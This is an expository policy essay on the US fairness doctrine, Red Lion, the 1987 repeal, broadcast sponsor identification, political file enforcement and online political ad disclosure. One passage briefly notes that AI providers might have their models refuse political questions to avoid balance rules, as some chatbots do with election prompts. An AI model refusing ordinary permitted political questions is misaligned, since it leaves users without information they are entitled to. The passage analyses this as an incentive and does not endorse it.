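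In 1967 the FCC added two stricter rules. If someone attacked the honesty or character of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue, the station had a week to notify the target, supply a script, tape or summary, and offer time to reply. The rule exempted newscasts, news interviews, live coverage of news events, and candidates' attacks on each other. If a station endorsed or opposed a candidate in an editorial, it had 24 hours to notify the candidates it had not endorsed, or the one it had opposed, and offer them a chance to reply. Under both rules the station lost its usual freedom to choose who would speak for the other side.

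### *Red Lion* and the scarcity rationale

The leading case began on 27 November 1964, when the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB carried a fifteen-minute programme by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. He attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Hargis told listeners that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges and had then worked for a magazine that championed communist causes. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station sent him its price list. The FCC ordered the station to give him time whether or not he could pay.

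The Supreme Court heard the case together with a challenge by broadcasters to the 1967 rules. *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) upheld both the order and the rules by eight votes to none. Justice Byron White's opinion starts from the premise that different media can justify different First Amendment standards. If everyone transmits at once, nobody is heard, so the government has to limit the number of licences. If a hundred people want to broadcast and there are ten frequencies, ninety will be refused, however good their claim. White concluded that the ten who receive licences have no better constitutional right to the airwaves than the ninety who don't.

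White reasoned that the government could therefore attach conditions to a licence. It could have divided each frequency among several users by the hour or the day, so requiring a station to share a little time after a personal attack was a milder step. He considered the most important First Amendment interest to be "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters". He feared that without such rules station owners could sell time only to the highest bidders and air only people they agreed with.

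The broadcasters argued that stations would avoid controversial issues if covering them meant having to give away airtime. White called this danger "at best speculative", and noted that the FCC could insist on adequate coverage and that the president of CBS had recently promised to keep covering such issues. He added that the Court would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

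The broadcasters also argued that frequencies were no longer scarce. White replied that demand for spectrum had grown along with the technology for using it. According to FCC figures he quoted, all 264 commercial channels in the older VHF television band were taken or applied for in the hundred largest markets, but 84 of the 297 in the newer UHF band were still available. He therefore also argued that established stations owed their audiences and network contracts partly to the government's decision to license them first.

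The opinion was narrower than its language about listeners' rights suggests. White noted that the First Amendment problems would be more serious if the FCC had forbidden a programme or imposed the government's own view.

### Advertisers and newspapers

In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Court held that putting listeners' rights first did not entitle members of the public to airtime. The party's national committee wanted to buy time to comment on public issues, and the Court ruled that stations could refuse such advertisements. Listeners had an interest in hearing a range of views, but the broadcaster still decided who would express them. Justice William O. Douglas, who had not taken part in *Red Lion*, wrote separately that he would not have supported that decision and that radio and television deserved the same protection as newspapers.

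A year later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the justices unanimously struck down Florida's right of reply against newspapers. They reasoned that editors who faced such a law "might well conclude that the safe course is to avoid controversy". Five years earlier, in *Red Lion*, the Court had called the same danger speculative.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the effects of a right of reply. A newspaper can add a page, but a station has only 24 hours in a day, so if a right of reply deters newspaper editors, it should deter broadcasters more. The cases differ in that broadcasters need a licence and newspapers do not. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) doubted that the doctrine would have survived if the Court had applied the newspaper standard to it.

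The report also argued that limited spectrum might justify licensing but was no reason to supervise what licensees discussed.

### How often the FCC acted

Someone who thought a station had been one-sided could complain to the FCC, which might ask the station to explain itself. If the FCC rejected the explanation, it usually ordered the station to provide airtime. It could also refuse to renew the station's licence.

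Most complaints failed. *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (Friendly, 1975), a history by a former head of CBS News, gives a figure of about 356 complaints in 1965, when the FCC licensed about 8,500 stations. The FCC asked for more information in 169 cases. It rejected the complaints that followed controversial network documentaries such as *Harvest of Shame*, and did not find a network in violation until 1968. In that case the NBC newsman Chet Huntley had criticised meat inspection on the radio without mentioning that he owned a cattle ranch. NBC's penalty was to provide a few minutes of airtime.

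The risk was more serious for a small station. WXUR, a Pennsylvania station controlled by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire, refused to comply with the doctrine and lost its licence in 1972. Such losses were very rare, but a few were enough to worry an owner who stood to lose the whole business. Stations also had to pay for lawyers and research to answer an inquiry, even when they won.

### The campaign against right-wing radio

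In October 1963 Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to President Kennedy, asked a housing official named Wayne Phillips to find out whether the doctrine could help the president's programme. Supporters of the test-ban treaty had already used it. When Hargis or McIntire denounced the treaty on air, a committee founded at Kennedy's request wrote to stations demanding time to reply. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and Kennedy's aides gave the letters some of the credit.

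Phillips joined the Democratic National Committee in January 1964. The committee paid for a service to monitor right-wing broadcasts and wrote a kit explaining how to demand airtime. Phillips told Friendly that volunteers had obtained replies on more than 500 programmes. During the presidential campaign, the committee also set up a supposedly bipartisan council, which spent about $250,000 on broadcasts and literature against the far right. Bill Ruder, a public relations executive who worked on the project, said the strategy was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided carrying such programmes was too expensive.

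Cook was part of this effort. The committee promised before publication to buy 50,000 copies of his book on Goldwater, gave him research for a magazine article on right-wing radio, and helped him ask stations for time after Hargis's attack. Friendly found no sign that the justices who decided *Red Lion* knew any of this. The committee's role weakens White's view that self-censorship was speculative, since some of the people using the doctrine were trying to cause it, but it does not affect his reasoning about licences.

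The figures are less certain than the story itself. Martin Firestone, a lawyer and former FCC employee who advised the committee, reported in 1964 that 1,035 letters had produced 1,678 hours of free time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Camelot and misuse of the public interest*, which summarises a magazine article that Friendly published in 1975, gives 1,700 free broadcasts and a budget of $200,000. Samples and Matzko also count broadcasts. Hargis's programme lasted fifteen minutes and Cook's taped reply lasted three, so Firestone's 1,678 is more likely to be the number of broadcasts than of hours.

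Friendly relied on internal memos and on interviews with the organisers about ten years later. The editor of *The Nation* publicly denied one detail, that Phillips had suggested Cook's article, but Friendly stood by his account. The campaign's existence is well established because several organisers admitted to it, with some embarrassment. Its effect is harder to judge. Firestone claimed only that the letters "may have inhibited the stations", even when reporting to the people who had paid for them.

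Hazlett and Sosa (1998) go further in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, reporting that most stations stopped carrying Hargis. Samples and Matzko believe that hundreds of stations dropped conservative programmes altogether, but they attribute this to a wider effort that included targeted tax audits. They also claim that in the 1960s the FCC enforced the doctrine only against stations airing conservative programmes, which is hard to reconcile with its ruling against NBC.

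President Nixon's staff later tried similar methods on the television networks. His aide Charles Colson met network executives regularly and complained about their coverage. In 1970, after CBS offered the Democrats time to answer Nixon's speeches on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee brought a fairness complaint demanding time to respond to the Democrats. The FCC sided with the Republicans, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling. Nixon's allies also challenged the licences of television stations owned by the *Washington Post*, whose reporters were investigating Watergate. The stations kept their licences after costly proceedings.

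In 1973 CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches, though its chairman, William Paley, denied that he had given in to pressure. The doctrine's influence is difficult to separate from that of licensing in general, because an administration that could threaten a station's licence had leverage over its owner even without a fairness rule. But the doctrine did give officials a respectable reason to complain about particular programmes.

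### Evidence that stations avoided controversy

In its 1985 report, the FCC concluded that the doctrine reduced the coverage it was supposed to encourage. The agency had received formal comments from more than a hundred parties and held two days of hearings. A station could satisfy its duty to cover controversial issues with very little programming, and the FCC presumed that it had done so. A federal court noted in 1977 that the agency had upheld only one complaint under this duty in the doctrine's history. But any controversial programme, even on an issue the station had no duty to cover, could oblige it to air opposing views, possibly for free. The FCC argued that stations therefore had a reason to cover only the minimum.

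AI providers would have a similar incentive if a law required balance whenever a model discussed a political issue. A provider could avoid most of the risk by having the model refuse such questions, as some chatbots already do with election prompts. A duty to answer might prevent this, but the FCC hardly ever enforced a similar duty on broadcasters.

Much of the FCC's evidence came from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine to end. The CBS anchorman Dan Rather recalled that journalists at a Houston radio station used to discuss how the FCC might react to a report, a worry he had not encountered at newspapers. His account is good evidence that the journalists were worried, but he did not mention a story that the station had dropped. A dispute over a bottle-recycling measure in California is stronger evidence that the doctrine kept material off the air. When the measure's supporters learned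 that the drinks industry had prepared advertisements against it, they wired 500 stations to demand free airtime from any that ran them. Two-thirds of the stations refused the advertisements.

Defenders thought broadcasters exaggerated the burden. The complaint figures support them, since most stations could expect to go many years without an inquiry and the usual penalty was small. The networks had also insisted in the 1960s that government pressure would not affect their journalism, which is hard to reconcile with their later testimony. But an average across all stations is a poor measure of the burden on small stations that earned their money from controversial preachers and could not afford a lawyer.

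The end of the doctrine in 1987 allowed a different kind of test, a comparison of radio formats before and after. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) made this comparison in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* According to their later article, they used an industry yearbook that listed each station's main formats, meaning those it broadcast for more than twenty hours a week, from 1975 to 1995. They sorted the formats into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religion, foreign-language and mixed.

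Information formats made up 4.3 percent of AM radio formats in 1975, about 6.7 percent in 1987 and 27.6 percent in 1995. The change after 1987 was statistically significant. In 1981 the FCC had dropped other programming rules for radio, including a guideline that AM stations give 8 percent of their time to non-entertainment programming, with little effect on the supply of information. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the fairness doctrine had been holding back controversial programming.

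The main rival explanation is that music was moving to FM, where it sounded better. FM overtook AM in listening in 1979, and the number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995 while the number of AM stations rose by 11 percent. AM owners needed something else to broadcast, and talk doesn't require high fidelity. Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM had this advantage, but argue that the doctrine had stopped owners from using it. The timing supports their argument, because the surge came eight years after FM took the lead.

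The results for FM are less favourable. Repeal applied to both AM and FM, yet information's share of FM formats rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 percent over the twenty years. Repeal therefore seems to have mattered mostly where owners already had a commercial reason to switch. The doctrine also ended everywhere at once, so no stations remained under it for comparison. Other changes in the late 1980s could have contributed, such as Rush Limbaugh's talk show going national in 1988.

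A format count also cannot show whether listeners heard more than one side. A station that broadcast a single conservative host all day would count as informational. Later writers have been more interested in this question. The historian Paul Matzko, quoted by Econlib (2021), argues that talk radio leaned right partly because public radio had already attracted left-leaning listeners. A reader objected that if demand on the two sides were similar, public radio should have a comparable audience. Myerson's history thesis *Fairness Deregulated* (2023) treats the repeal as part of the background to today's partisan media. Both accounts describe what followed repeal, and neither repeats Hazlett and Sosa's test with a better comparison.

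Some defenders of the doctrine care more about the range of views on the radio than the amount of talk. The media scholar Victor Pickard, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the doctrine as one of the few victories of a 1940s movement against commercial control of broadcasting. He thinks freedom of the press includes the public's freedom to hear diverse views, and that advertisers and owners can suppress views as effectively as governments. By this reasoning, more talk from fewer perspectives would be a loss. This is a reason to want balance, but it does not rebut the evidence that officials and parties used the doctrine against their opponents.

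### Repeal

In 1985 the FCC was unsure whether it had the power to end the doctrine, so it left it in place. If Congress had made the doctrine law in 1959, only Congress could remove it. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that Congress had not done so. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law, and President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. In August the FCC announced that it would no longer enforce the doctrine, in a ruling on a complaint by the Syracuse Peace Council, an activist group, about a television station that had aired advertisements for a nuclear power plant.

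Civil liberties and civil rights groups protested against the repeal, as did the oil company Mobil and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan. Despite their differences, all of them could expect to want airtime to reply on stations they didn't own. Twenty years later, Magarian (2008) observed in *Substantive Media Regulation* that few people still spoke well of the doctrine.

The FCC had repealed the doctrine as both bad policy and unconstitutional. In 1989 the appeals court upheld the repeal on the policy ground alone and did not decide the constitutional question, so *Red Lion* remained the law. The personal-attack and political-editorial rules, which the FCC had adopted as part of the doctrine, also remained in force. Broadcasters asked the FCC to reconsider these rules, but it failed to rule on their requests. In 2000 the appeals court ordered the FCC to abolish both rules.

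The Supreme Court has not overruled *Red Lion*, though according to the AEI commentary, today's justices would be unlikely to decide it the same way. The scarcity rationale still has supporters, including Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast debate *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025), Thomas Hazlett, the economist who studied the repeal, called the theory of physical scarcity wrong technically and economically, and said the law should follow *Tornillo*. Feld answered that broadcasting is scarce in a way that gold is not, because the government decides how many licences exist, for example by choosing how wide a channel should be. His argument does not depend on counting stations, but it would be no easier to extend to AI, because the US government does not decide how many companies may offer a chatbot.

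## Sponsor identification and the public political file, 1927 to 2025

After the fairness doctrine ended, stations could broadcast only one side of an argument, but they still had to tell the audience who was paying for it. That duty, like the equal opportunities rule, dates from the Radio Act of 1927. Section 19 of the act required a station to announce on air when someone else had paid for a broadcast, and Congress kept the requirement as section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934. The political file, which began in 1938, added a written record of who had tried to buy political airtime. Neither duty limits what an advertiser may say, which helps to explain why both have survived in court.

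### Naming the sponsor

A commercial advertiser can usually satisfy section 317 by mentioning its product, because that makes the sponsor clear. For political programmes and controversial issues, the FCC may also require an announcement when the station received the material free or for a token price.

Sometimes a sponsorship announcement tells viewers all they need. Judge Walker (2022), in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission*, quotes the announcement that introduced Ronald Reagan's televised speech for Barry Goldwater in October 1964. It named the sponsor as "TV for Goldwater-Miller" and added that the group was acting on Goldwater's behalf. Viewers learn much less when they hear only that a group with a vague patriotic name paid for an advertisement.

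The FCC's rule requires the announcement to "fully and fairly disclose the true identity" of the sponsor. If an agent buys the time for someone else, the station must name that person if it knows, or could learn with reasonable diligence, who they are. The rule clearly bars a station from naming an advertising agency instead of its client. The rule is less clear about what a station should do when one rich donor supplies most of a group's money, because the group exists and bought the time.

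Congress added section 317(c) in 1960, after scandals over record companies that secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs. It requires a station to make reasonable efforts to get the information it needs to identify sponsors from its employees and the people it deals with directly. *Loveday v. FCC* (1983) arose from tobacco companies' funding of a campaign against a California smoking measure. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a station could meet the requirement by asking the party that paid it.

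In 2014, three campaign-finance groups (the Campaign Legal Center, the Sunlight Foundation and Common Cause) tested the rule again by complaining about advertisements on WJLA in Washington and KGW in Portland, Oregon. WJLA had named the sponsor of one advertisement as NextGen Climate Action Committee, a political action committee backed by the billionaire Tom Steyer. The groups argued that the true sponsor was Steyer.

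FCC staff rejected both complaints that September, according to Next TV's *FCC Rejects Disclosure Complaint Against WJLA, KGW*. They found too little evidence that the stations had reason to doubt the named sponsors. They conceded that WJLA's journalists might have come across facts that raised questions about Steyer's role, but declined to act because of First Amendment interests. They added that they might have taken a different view if the groups had first brought their evidence to the stations. Common Cause replied that the FCC was making it take extra steps to get an existing law enforced.

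The FCC had some reason for caution, because a station that had to decide whether a group was a front for its largest donor would be making a contested political judgement during a campaign, and might turn the group away to be safe. But the staff's approach left outsiders to find the evidence and persuade each station while the advertisement was still running.

### A duty to ask

The appeals court returned to the question after reports in the 2010s of Chinese and Russian state programming on American stations. In one case, an arm of the Chinese government used a subsidiary to lease almost all the airtime on a Washington-area station. The FCC's rules required stations to name the sponsor of such programmes but not to disclose the sponsor's ties to a foreign state.

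In 2021 the FCC adopted a rule for stations that leased out blocks of airtime. The station had to tell the lessee about the disclosure requirement and ask whether the lessee, or anyone further back in the production or distribution of the programme, was a foreign government or its agent. It then had to check the lessee's name on the Justice Department's foreign agents website and in the FCC's reports on foreign media outlets, and keep a record of all these steps.

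The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) challenged the website checks and won. Walker's opinion for a unanimous panel rests on the wording of section 317(c). Congress had told stations to seek information from employees and sponsors, and the FCC had added two more sources. The agency's general power to write rules did not let it change the method Congress had chosen. The statute, he wrote, "imposes a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", and does not make a station responsible for whether the answers are true. A critic writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation objected that the two databases were readily available and that the court had ignored the context in which Congress wrote the provision.

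The FCC tried again in 2024. A station can now meet its duty either by certifying that it asked the questions and requesting a signed certificate from the lessee, or by asking the lessee to search the two databases for the lessee's own name and send a screenshot. The station has complied even if the lessee ignores the request or lies. The new rule also covers advertisements about political issues and paid public service announcements, which the earlier rule mostly left out. It exempts candidates' own advertisements, because candidates already have to identify themselves and may not accept foreign money.

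NAB sued again and lost. In the second *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Henderson (2025) explained that stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers". The certificate is still of some use because it creates a written record of any lie, but a foreign government willing to deceive a station can reach the audience under another name.

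The 2025 decision also dealt with free speech. NAB pointed out that the rule covered a group's advertisement but exempted the same message from a candidate. The court agreed that this distinction depended on content, which would normally trigger strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. It did not apply that test, partly because stations hold a licence to use a public resource and partly because the rule required disclosure and did not suppress speech. Only the disclosure reason would help a law that applied to AI companies. The rule passed exacting scrutiny, a somewhat easier test that requires a disclosure rule to be closely related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. NAB had not argued that the government was forcing stations to speak, and the court did not decide that question.

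The FCC put the new requirements into force for leases on 7 June 2026 but suspended the certificate and screenshot procedures for issue advertisements and paid announcements for up to two years. According to the FCC (2026), nobody had yet shown that any foreign government was buying such advertisements. A station that actually knows a foreign government has bought one must still disclose this on air.

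### From the filing cabinet to the database

For more than sixty years, the FCC's 1938 rule required stations to keep records only of requests for airtime made by candidates or on their behalf. These records helped rival candidates claim equal time, a right that outside groups did not have.

Congress filled this gap in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. It wrote the political file into section 315 of the Communications Act and extended it to anyone's request to buy time for a message about a "political matter of national importance". The Supreme Court upheld the requirement 5–4 in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, noted that stations had kept similar records for candidates for decades, a task the FCC estimated at six or seven hours a year per station. He also thought the new records would help the public see how much money groups were spending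 to support a candidate.

These records were on paper at each station, so anyone comparing spending across a state had to visit every station in it. In 2012 the FCC ordered television stations to upload them to a database on its website. Stations affiliated with the four largest networks in the fifty biggest markets had to begin on 2 August 2012, and the others followed in 2014.

Broadcasters fought the change. NAB challenged the rule in court, and a member of Congress added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped the FCC from enforcing it, though a House committee removed the provision. Benjamin Lennett and Tom Glaisyer, in CJR's *Building a multi-platform media for—and by—the public*, found this resistance startling, since stations already had to make the same records public. But putting the records online let people use them from their desks, including competitors and commercial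 customers studying a station's prices and groups checking whether the records were complete.

In 2016 the FCC extended online filing to radio stations, cable systems and satellite services. Advertising on websites and social media remained outside the system, and the largest platforms later built their own ad libraries.

### One entry, line by line

*Political file*, the FCC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what each record must contain. Suppose a nonprofit called the Lakeside Families Fund asks a television station for eight thirty-second spots that criticise a Senate candidate, Jane Roe, for her position on a Medicare bill now before Congress. A complete entry might look like this.

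| Required information | The station's entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the station accepted the request | Accepted, 3 October | Compare this with requests the station refused, which it must also record |
| Rate | $1,800 a spot, $14,400 in total | Add up spending, or compare the price with what candidates paid |
| Date and time of broadcast | Eight weekdays, 7 to 16 October, with the minute each spot ran | Work out who was probably watching |
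| Class of time | Fixed position, which the station may not resell to a higher bidder | Tell whether two prices are comparable |
| Candidate, election or issue | Jane Roe, US Senate; November general election; Medicare bill | Find other advertisements about the same race or issue |
| Buyer and contact | Lakeside Families Fund, with a named person's address and telephone number | Contact the group |
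| Officers or directors | The president, the treasurer and three other directors | Look for the same people in other groups |

If Roe's own campaign had bought the time, the last two lines would give her name, her campaign committee and its treasurer. Stations must also log free time they provide for candidates' use, a duty that came up in the FCC's 2026 inquiry into the talk show *The View*.

The entry does not include the advertisement, so a reader can learn that the group spent $14,400 on a message about Roe and Medicare, but not what the message claimed or whether it was true. The entry also does not list the group's donors.

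A station must upload the order when the request comes in and add the invoice once the spots have run, because what a buyer ordered often differs from what aired. Stations must upload each record "as soon as possible", which the rule defines as immediately unless the circumstances are unusual. Equal time requests have a one-week limit, so a rival can lose the claim if a record goes up ten days late.

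The two-year retention period is long enough for a complaint about a current campaign. But senators serve six-year terms, so a station may discard its records of a Senate race four years before voters next fill the seat.

Real entries were often less complete than the example. In early 2014 WDIV in Detroit aired an advertisement by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity that attacked Gary Peters, a congressman running for the Senate, for supporting the Affordable Care Act. According to the FCC, in *Complaints Involving the Political Files of WCNC-TV, Inc* (2019), the station's entry gave Peters's surname and the office he was seeking but left out the health care law and the group's officers. The station had uploaded the orders but did not add the final details until 1 April.

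### Eleven complaints

In May 2014, the Campaign Legal Center and the Sunlight Foundation complained to the FCC about eleven television stations, including WDIV. Some of the stations first argued that the groups had no right to complain, because the online file was for local viewers and the groups were national organisations based elsewhere. The FCC disagreed, because Congress had opened the records to the public without limiting who could object to their contents. The ruling greatly increased the number of people who could check on stations, since only a rival candidate can bring an equal opportunities claim.

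Much of the dispute was about the word "or". The statute requires stations to record the candidate, the election or the issue to which an advertisement refers, "as applicable". Several stations thought they could choose one. The FCC held that they had to record every one that the advertisement mentioned. Otherwise one station could list an advertisement under the candidate's name while another listed it under health care, and nobody searching the files would know that both entries were for the same advertisement.

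WFLA in Tampa had not recorded the candidates or issues mentioned in an advertisement by the Republicans' congressional campaign committee. The station argued that readers could work out the candidates from the sponsor's name and other details in the file. The FCC replied that this would make the public do a job that Congress had given to stations.

The stations also objected that they could not be expected to investigate the groups that bought their time. The FCC partly accepted this objection. If a group names only one officer, the station must ask once whether there are others, and may then record whatever it is told. The FEC lets a political action committee register with one person as both treasurer and record keeper, so a single name may be a complete and truthful answer.

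In the order, the FCC also explained which advertisements belong in the file. An advertisement about a candidate for governor belongs there if it discusses a national issue such as immigration reform, but not if it discusses only state issues. Ordinary commercial advertisements do not belong there, even if a wheelchair company mentions Medicare coverage or a car dealer promotes a presidential election sale. KMSP in Minneapolis had carried an advertisement about Senator Al Franken and a proposed tax rule for nonprofits. The proposal was not a bill in Congress, so it did not meet the FCC's definition of a national legislative issue. The station still had to record the advertisement because the statute's list of national political matters is not exhaustive.

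The FCC formally admonished eight of the eleven stations without fining them. It did not admonish the other three, which had recorded some of the required information before the rules were clear. The decision took more than five years. The FCC's Media Bureau had issued a similar ruling in January 2017, and in *FCC Orders Broadcast Stations to Follow Regulations Requiring Transparency in Political Ads*, the Campaign Legal Center welcomed it as an expansive reading of the rules. The FCC set that ruling aside four weeks later so that the full commission could consider the complaints, and did not rule until October 2019. By then three federal elections had passed, and under the two-year rule the stations could have discarded the disputed records.

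On the same day, the FCC admonished WCPO in Cincinnati in a dispute over a sponsor the station had listed by initials. Next TV's *FCC Admonishes More Stations for Political Ad Non-Disclosures* reports that the FCC later admonished two Atlanta stations for leaving out requests from issue advertisers. Meanwhile, broadcasters petitioned against the October rulings.

The eleven cases were probably not exceptional. The Campaign Legal Center reviewed 1,220 political advertising records from Florida, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania and concluded that 35 percent lacked required information, according to Next TV's *FCC Resolves Political Ad Complaints*. That figure may be somewhat high, because the center was campaigning for stricter enforcement and applying its own reading of rules that stations disputed. But the FCC's 2020 investigation of radio found worse compliance.

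### The radio settlements of 2020

One part of that investigation began when FCC staff asked Entercom, one of the largest radio companies, whether a particular person had tried to buy advertising time before the 2018 midterm elections. Entercom found no record of a request. Law360 reports that three Entercom stations had uploaded no political records in 2018, although they had presumably carried some candidates' advertising. The staff then examined all 234 Entercom stations and found that 196 had broken the rules.

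In July 2020 the FCC announced consent decrees (negotiated settlements) with Entercom, Alpha Media, Beasley, Cumulus, iHeartMedia and Salem. Together the six groups owned more than 1,800 stations, according to the Texas Association of Broadcasters' *Political File Violations Land Six Radio Groups in FCC Consent Decrees*.

The decree with Cumulus, which owned 424 stations in 87 markets, shows how the problem came to light during licence renewal, when a station must certify that it has followed the rules. Cumulus had filed 209 renewal applications and could certify that its political files complied in only 19 percent of them, or about 40. In most of the others, it had posted records late.

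In the FCC's *Online Political Files of Cumulus Media New Holdings Inc* (2020), Cumulus admitted political file violations and agreed to appoint a senior compliance officer who reported to the chief executive, write a compliance manual and checklist, and train staff every year. It also had to send the FCC a report on the sixty days before the November 2020 election and another on six months of 2021. In return, the FCC closed its investigation and resumed processing the licence renewals, but kept the right to cite the violations if Cumulus broke the rules again.

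Cumulus paid no penalty. The FCC cited the company's cooperation and the pandemic's damage to radio advertising. *FCC Focuses on Review of Broadcasters' Online Political Files*, a client note from the law firm Lerman Senter, gives a similar explanation for the whole group. Dozens more stations, many of them small, settled in the following months.

Before it signed the decree, Cumulus agreed to a five-week trial in February and March 2020 and reported full compliance for that period. Stations could evidently upload records on time when someone was checking. But the general check came at licence renewal, which happens every eight years for a radio station, long after most of the elections concerned.

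Rival candidates sometimes exposed missing records faster. One television station signed a consent decree after a candidate complained that the station's file held no record of an opponent's advertisements, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues Political File Rule Clarifications*.

By 2025 the FCC was enforcing its rules on other parts of the public file. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025), another law firm's digest, describes settlements with stations that were late uploading lists of their community programming and certificates about advertising to children. The FCC's settlement with the television company Sinclair that June covered late uploads to the public file, but the main dispute was about children's programmes.

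### Records that few people could use

The online files made possible some research that would have been impractical before 2012. Moshary's comparison of what campaigns and political action committees paid in that year's presidential race depended on the prices that stations disclosed. The groups that filed complaints in 2014 could read the files of stations in Tampa, Phoenix and Detroit online.

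But the FCC's database held documents rather than structured data. Stations uploaded their own order forms, contracts and invoices, often as scanned images, and the FCC did not require a common format. Some stations used a form from NAB, and others used the output of their sales software. A reader could open one station's folder and see what a campaign had paid, but could not search the database for how much a group had spent in Ohio.

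Journalists first tried to solve this with volunteers. In 2012 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica ran Free the Files, a project in which members of the public read the documents and typed in details such as the buyer and the total price. Jonathan Stray, a journalist and computer scientist, later trained a neural network on those transcriptions. He reported in 2019 that it extracted the correct total from about 90 percent of documents not used in training.

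That was a good result for forms with so many layouts, but not accurate enough to add up spending without checking. Among 1,000 documents, about 100 totals would be wrong, and a single misplaced decimal point could outweigh dozens of small purchases. AI models have improved a great deal since then and would probably make fewer mistakes. They would still count money more than once unless they recognised when an order, its revision and the final invoice described the same purchase.

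Better software does not help with sponsors whose names reveal nothing, such as Common Cause's imaginary example, Americans for Apple Pie. Several advertisers in the 2014 complaints were nonprofits, which generally do not have to publish their donors. For such a group, the list of officers may be the best clue in the file to who is behind it, but that list was among the items stations most often left incomplete.

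Missing records are even harder to deal with, because a researcher who opens an empty folder cannot tell whether the station sold no political time or failed to report it. Finding out requires a separate source, such as a recording of the broadcasts or a campaign's spending reports to the FEC.

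## Online platforms and political ad records, 2017 to 2026

In 2016 a television station had to log the sale of a political advertisement in its political file, but a website selling the same advertisement had no such duty. The gap attracted little attention until September 2017, when Facebook (now Meta) disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought about 3,000 advertisements on its site for roughly $100,000. Most of them dealt with subjects that already divided Americans, such as race and gun rights, and did not mention a candidate.

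A month later the Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner introduced the Honest Ads Act, with support from the Republican John McCain. The trade publication AdExchanger reported that the sponsors hoped to pass it well before the 2018 midterm elections. The bill adapted the political file to the internet. Augusta Free Press' *Spanberger continues efforts to strengthen U.S. election security* describes a later version, which would require platforms with at least 50 million monthly viewers to keep a public file of election ads from anyone who spent more than $500 on them in total, and to make all reasonable efforts to keep foreign buyers out. The law requires less of broadcasters, who must ask their customers about foreign sponsors but do not have to investigate the answers.

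Congress has not passed the bill. ProPublica's *S.486* page shows that the 2023 version went to the Senate Rules Committee on the day Klobuchar introduced it and made no further progress. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Online records have therefore depended on the platforms and a few states.

### What the ad libraries show

Facebook and Google each opened an ad library, a searchable public archive of ads, in 2018. Facebook's covers ads about "social issues, elections, or politics". Google defined its category more narrowly, around candidates, parties and ballot measures. An ad about guns or race that mentions no candidate, like most of the Russian ads, would belong in Facebook's archive but not in Google's.

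Meta says it offers "more transparency into political advertising than TV, radio or any other digital advertising platform", in a statement quoted in the Courier-Herald's *Bob Ferguson on making Meta play by the rules*. This is fair in some respects. Meta's library shows the advertisement itself, which a station's political file does not, and keeps it for seven years, while stations have to keep their files for only two.

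The library's spending data is much less exact, because it gives the price of each advertisement as a range. If a reader finds 400 advertisements about a city ballot measure, each listed at $100 to $499, the total spent could be anywhere from $40,000 to nearly $200,000. A station's file would give the price of every spot.

A more serious weakness is that the library can miss political advertisements altogether. Meta asks advertisers to declare them and uses its own checks to find the ones they don't declare. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues tested this system in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022). They collected 33.8 million advertisements from 215,030 advertisers, including 4.2 million in the political category, and compared Facebook's decisions with their own classification. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61 percent more undeclared political advertisements than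 it caught. In the United States, 55 percent of the undeclared advertisements it flagged as political were not political.

Facebook was also much worse at this in some countries than in the United States. The researchers could study only advertisers already in the library, so they could not count political advertisers who had never declared anything. Finding nothing in the library therefore presents the same difficulty as finding a station's folder empty.

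### Two state laws

Maryland passed its law in May 2018, mainly to counter foreign interference. It applied to any website that took money for political advertisements and had at least 100,000 American visitors a month. Once a buyer told the site that an advertisement was political, the site had 48 hours to post the names of the buyer and the people who controlled it, along with the total price. The site also had to keep a second set of records for the state election board. If a site did not comply, the attorney general could ask a court to order the advertisement's removal.

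Washington State already had a broader law, the Fair Campaign Practices Act of 1972, which requires every "commercial advertiser" to open its records of political advertising to the public. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) says this covers everyone from "Mom-and-Pop print shops" to the largest companies in the world. In 2018 the commission, which enforces the act, specified that digital platforms were included and had to describe the audiences they targeted and reached. Unlike Maryland's, Washington's duty did not depend on the buyer's declaration, so a platform had to identify political advertisements itself.

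| | Broadcast political file | Meta's Ad Library | Maryland's law | Washington's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the advertisement | No | Yes | Yes, for the state | Yes |
| Price | Exact | A range | Total paid | Exact, with payment dates and method |
| Audience | Time of broadcast only | Approximate size | Approximate audience and number of views, for the state | Groups targeted and reached, and number of views |
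| Kept for | At least two years | Seven years | At least one year after the election | At least five years |
| Open to | Anyone, online | Anyone, online | Partly the public, partly the state | Anyone, online or on request |

### The newspapers' victory in Maryland

The *Washington Post*, the *Baltimore Sun* and several smaller newspapers sued in August 2018. A district judge blocked Maryland from enforcing the platform rules against them, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit unanimously upheld that order in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019).

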